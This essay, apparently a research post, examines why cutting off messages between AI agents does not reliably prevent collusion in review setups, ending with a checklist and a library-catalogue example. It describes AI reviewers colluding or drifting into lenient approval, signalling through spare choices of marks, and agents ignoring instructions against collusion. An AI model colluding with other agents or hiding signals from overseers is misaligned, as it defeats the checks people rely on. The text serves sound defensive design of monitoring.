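Cutting off messages should help most in three situations. The first is when there are many agents, because one that does not understand or accept the plan can be enough to ruin it. The second is when each agent has only its own noisy evidence of what the others did, because messages would help them detect cheating, as Awaya and Krishna proved for two firms. The third is when agents meet only once and act at the same time. Without messages, they can then coordinate only through convergence, which the developer can make less likely by using different models.

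### Why it is not enough

Suppose a model reviewing work misses 10% of faults. If three copies of it erred independently, all three would miss only 0.1% of faults. But if half of each copy's misses come from a blind spot that all copies share, at least 5% of faults will get past any number of copies. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Shared mistakes leave the developer with the same faulty work as collusion would, although they are not collusion, since the agents need not gain from them.

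Similar agents might also cooperate because they expect to think alike. Hammond and colleagues describe an agent in a prisoner's dilemma played once that cooperates because it reasons that its opponent will probably make the same choice. If both players choose alike with probability *s*, cooperating in Andres's milder game earns an average of 90*s* + 70(1 − *s*), and defecting earns 80*s* + 100(1 − *s*). Cooperating is better if *s* is above 0.75, or above 0.91 in the harsher game.

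This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. The standard objection is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting earns 10 more in the milder game whatever the partner does. A developer does not need to settle this dispute, but does need to know how copies of the model behave. Anthropic's agents all defected, so similarity does not guarantee cooperation.

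Some critics of Drexler's approach expect very capable systems to cooperate whenever all of them would gain, because they could predict each other well enough without messages. Giving the systems different goals would still leave some common gains unless those goals were exactly opposed. A message ban cannot rule out such cooperation, but a common gain is not enough to produce it, as the many failed attempts by students and petrol retailers show. Drexler's other conditions are also meant to make prediction harder.

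Agents that meet repeatedly can also form precedents. Suppose a reviewer approves work that is slightly too thin. The writer submits more like it, a second reviewer sees that the first piece was approved, and soon the group has a lower standard that nobody proposed. Reid and colleagues call a broader version of this "shared-understanding drift", in which agents adapt to each other until they no longer read a task as the person who set it intended. Each step may look reasonable by itself. Language models also tend to move towards the apparent majority view, so other agents' visible verdicts have more influence on them.

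A message ban can also prevent useful coordination. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they flooded the system with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. A shared forum might have helped the agents agree on limits, but they could also have used it to collude.

Other simple safeguards can also fail. *Institutional AI* found that instructions not to collude were unreliable when collusion was profitable. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found that reading pricing agents' stated reasoning was not a sufficient safeguard either.

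### How far markets are a guide

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that make collusion easier in human markets. A few sellers meet repeatedly, can see what the others do, and have a lot to gain together. They can also detect and punish cheating. Newcomers find it hard to enter the market, and outsiders pay little attention. Several of these conditions also hold for a small team of AI agents. The same few agents may deal with each other thousands of times a day, and no newcomer can join unless the developer adds one.

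The comparison is weaker for the agents' incentives. Every seller gains from a higher price and can see its profit after each round. A writer and a reviewer may have no such shared gain. If the developer rewards the reviewer for finding faults, lenient reviews reduce its reward. Many language-model agents also receive no score while they work and do not learn from one task to the next, so they cannot discover by trial and error that being lenient with each other benefits them. The slow learning of the Q-learning programs is therefore an unlikely model for their behaviour, unless they learned similar habits in training.

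In other ways, the risk may be greater than in a market. Colluding sellers are always tempted to undercut each other, but Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents may also collude when their interests are complementary. If both writer and reviewer want the task finished, neither gains by breaking the arrangement, and they need only coordinate, like Alice and Bob in the coin-guessing game. A writer and its reviewer may also be two copies of one model, whereas competing companies have different managers.

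Some remedies for cartels transfer well to AI agents. Idowu and colleagues describe how sealed bids weaken a cartel, because a member can undercut the others before they can notice and respond. Similarly, a developer can have reviewers give their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Penalties are harder to transfer. It may be unclear which agent caused a pattern that emerged from many interactions, and penalizing one agent has little effect if its owner can replace it with a slightly altered copy.

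Unlike a competition regulator, a developer can also erase an agent's memory, replay the same task with a different partner, or force one agent to be strict and watch how the others respond. These tests can help identify how the agents coordinate.

### A checklist

Before considering what agents can see, a developer should ask whether they could gain anything together at someone else's expense. If so, or if the answer is unclear, six questions help to judge how much a message ban leaves open:

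| Question | Coordination is easier if | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees whose actions? | Every agent sees what the others do | Hide verdicts from other reviewers |
| How finely do they see them? | Actions have many visible values | Show only the distinctions the task needs |
| How often do they meet? | The same agents meet again and remember | Clear their memory or change partners |
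| How long is the delay? | Agents can respond at once | Release results in batches |
| What does it cost to vary an action? | Some choices make no difference to the result | Remove those choices |
| Do the agents share a model? | They have the same training and instructions | Use a different model for checking |

These changes can have side effects. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which larger price steps made collusion harder, but Calvano and colleagues' programs colluded more with 15 possible prices than with 100. A coarser scale carries less information, but it can also make it easier for agents to settle on the same choice. Delays weaken punishment but also slow down useful corrections.

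How much an agent loses by varying an action deserves as much attention as how many options it has. An agent that handles thousands of minor tasks might be able to vary a few of them while losing almost nothing, much as the Sydney petrol chains signalled with a few stations.

If the agents share a model, good answers to the other five questions are not enough, because agents can converge without seeing each other. Anderson recommends that agents which check others run on a different model from the agents they check, ideally one from a different family. This should help, but it is not a complete solution, because the four agents that searched for the imaginary contact list included models from different companies.

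### Checking a library catalogue

A town library might use three AI agents to describe 200 books a day for its online catalogue. One agent writes the descriptions, and the other two each mark them from 1 to 10. If either reviewer gives a description less than 6, the writer has to revise it. The agents cannot message each other, but each sees every mark immediately, along with all marks from the past month. All three are copies of the same model, with instructions to finish the day's list.

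The agents could all gain from lenient reviews, because a rejected description means more work for all of them. But if the reviewers become lenient, readers get poor descriptions. The agents also see each other's actions immediately, interact 200 times a day and remember the results.

The marking scale is finer than a pass-or-fail decision needs. Any mark from 6 to 10 is a pass, so a reviewer can choose among five marks without changing the result. Each choice can carry up to 2.3 bits, or about 460 bits over a day, roughly as much as a 90-word note. The reviewers probably have no code for sending messages this way. More likely, standards will slip gradually, as one reviewer gives a thin description a 6, the other begins to do the same, and the writer learns from the recorded marks how little will pass.

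The library can start by replacing the marks with a pass or fail and hiding each reviewer's verdicts from the other. It can also have the reviewers judge each description without a record of earlier ones. The writer still needs to know what to correct, so the reviewers could tick boxes on a fixed form for a wrong date, a missing author or too little detail. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handovers like this mainly to prevent misunderstandings, but the form also limits what else a reviewer can convey. Replacing one reviewer with a different model would make shared blind spots less likely.

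A librarian could test the checks by adding ten descriptions with known faults each day, or 50 in a working week. If the two reviewers together normally let through five of the 50, and one week they let through 25, something has changed. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar test for people who oversee AI agents.

The librarian can then look for the cause by restoring the old arrangement for a week and comparing the results. If the reviewers are lenient only when they can see each other's verdicts and the record of past marks, they are probably following precedents or responding to each other. If they are just as lenient without this information, a shared habit is more likely. In that case, the library needs a different model or clearer instructions, and limiting communication further would not help much.
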